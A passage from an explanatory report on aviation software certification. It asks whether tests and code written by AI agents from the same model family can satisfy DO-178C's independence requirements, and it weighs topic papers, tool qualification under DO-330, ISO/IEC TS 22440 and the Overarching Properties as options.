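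EASA and FAA's *Criteria for accepting alternative standards* (2023) already goes further in defining independence. The document, written by a task force of authorities and industry representatives, sets out twenty criteria for judging whether another standard could be used in place of DO-178C. It describes independence as a way to reduce errors that could occur when "the same person or tool" carries out a step and checks it, or produces an item and verifies it. Under that wording, two sessions of one AI model are hard to defend as independent because they are the same tool. Whether two models from one family also count as the same tool is more open to argument.

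The criteria don't bind an applicant who follows DO-178C. They also exclude AI and machine learning, which the task force thought raised challenges far beyond development assurance. But they show that regulators and industry could agree on a definition in which a shared tool counts against independence.

RTCA and EUROCAE have other options. They could add a condition such as this one, which is invented:

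> The applicant shall identify any AI model, training data or instructions that both the developer and the verifier used to interpret the requirements, and shall show how the verification would detect an error from that source.

The phrase "to interpret the requirements" keeps the condition narrow. It doesn't cover a compiler or text editor that both engineers use, but it does cover a tester asking an assistant from the coding agent's model family what "not locked down" means. The condition's weakness is that applicants often couldn't comply with the part about training data, which AI developers seldom disclose in full.

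A rule forbidding one model family from interpreting requirements for both code and tests would be much easier to audit. But it would also encourage applicants to treat a second company's name as proof of independence, and pairs like text-unicorn and Palmyra show how badly wrong that can be. The invented condition addresses the problem more directly because it requires evidence of detection, but authorities would need to agree on what evidence is enough, such as the trial described above.

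### Guidance without a new edition

Clarifying the existing definition would be quicker than replacing it. RTCA and EUROCAE could add a discussion paper to DO-248C, or their user group, the Forum for Aeronautical Software, could publish a topic paper. Either could follow the example of the Forum's paper on who may write a tool's test cases, which answers one question from industry in two short paragraphs. A future working group may take such papers into account.

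A topic paper on AI-written tests is an option and not an existing proposal. It could usefully answer three narrow questions:

- Can a separate session of an AI model be the "person" who writes the low-level tests?
- Does an engineer who approves an agent's expected results become their author, or only one who works them out first?
- May the testing agent see the source code when it fills a gap in structural coverage?

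The forum seems to handle narrow questions better than broad ones. It answered the question about test cases but could not agree on the general effect of dissimilar tools, and it would probably also fail to agree on a broad paper about "AI and independence".

### Tool qualification for AI models

DO-330 would need additions before an applicant could qualify the testing agent. None of the following is a published proposal. RTCA and EUROCAE could let a tool's operational requirements include a measured miss rate with a stated confidence, and could specify which changes to a model or its instructions require a new trial. They could also extend FAQ D.7, which covers keeping one error from affecting two tools. Pothon reads it as ruling out shared code components such as libraries, and a revised answer could say whether the same applies to shared training data or a common ancestor model.

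Standards work on AI tools is further along outside aviation, in the draft technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440. The scope of Part 1 includes the use of AI "to design, develop and verify safety-related functions", according to *Artificial intelligence*, a page from the German standards body DIN. That covers both the agent that writes the code and the agent that writes the tests.

The specification is unfinished. Comments on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, according to its ISO/IEC entry, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. Reynolds & Moore (2026), announcing a 30 June webinar on the specification, warned that its content might still change.

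Even a finished ISO/IEC TS 22440 would not apply to aircraft automatically, since its drafters intend it for use alongside an industry's own functional safety standards. The task force's reports describe how authorities could recognize an outside standard. A working group would assess it against the twenty criteria, identify the gaps and propose ways to fill them. The authorities could then recognize it in a new advisory circular and its European equivalent. The task force tried its criteria on ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard. But the criteria exclude AI, so someone would have to extend them before a working group could apply them to TS 22440.

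### Overarching Properties

An applicant could also leave DO-178C's objectives behind and propose another means of compliance. The most developed candidate is a set of three Overarching Properties, which a product must possess for an authority to approve it:

- **Intent:** the defined behaviour is what people actually need.
- **Correctness:** the product behaves as defined under foreseeable operating conditions.
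- **Innocuity:** any part of the product that the definition doesn't call for has no unacceptable effect.

The applicant argues for each property from stated premises and supplies evidence for every premise. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) reports that the FAA and NASA are considering the properties as a foundation for approving software that existing standards can't handle. The report, which the FAA sponsored but which is not FAA policy, builds such arguments for a hypothetical neural network that uses cameras to steer an aircraft to the runway's centre line after touchdown. The researchers started with a level D example, then assumed level A to make the exercise demanding.

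Their case concerns AI that runs on the aircraft, but the method could apply to conventional code that an AI agent wrote. For the gear warning, the argument for correctness might rest on the premise that the tests would fail if the code reflected a misreading of its requirement. That premise depends on a second one, that the testing agent would not misread the requirement in the same way. An applicant can satisfy DO-178C's independence marks by naming two engineers, without addressing the second premise. An argument built on the Overarching Properties would have to state and support it, probably with a trial like the one above.

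The Overarching Properties therefore remove the question of whether a session is a person, but they don't supply the missing evidence. They also require more judgement from the authority, which has to assess an argument instead of a table of objectives. *From Skepticism to Understanding*, a NASA paper, disputes the common complaint that the properties are too abstract to be practical. It also lists as a misconception that they need to be compatible with compliance by checklist, so an applicant should not expect to convert such an argument back into 25 filled circles.

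### The case for leaving the rules alone

Existing rules already allow the plan above, in which people verify the AI's drafts, so no applicant has to wait for a committee.

New rules could also do harm. A definition based on today's model families might be outdated in a few years, yet remain in use for much longer, as the current edition of DO-178C has been in place since 2011. A definition that is too broad might cover ordinary practices, such as two engineers using the same reference book. Qualification guidance published before a convincing trial might set a pass mark without evidence, which later applicants would treat as settled.

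These are good reasons not to grant AI-written tests more credit yet, but they give less support for leaving the present wording unexplained. The argument for the existing rules assumes that people verify the drafts, but a signature alone doesn't show whether an engineer worked out every expected result or quickly approved them all. A short topic paper defining the author of a test as whoever derives its expected result from the requirement would distinguish the two cases, and it would add no work for a careful applicant.
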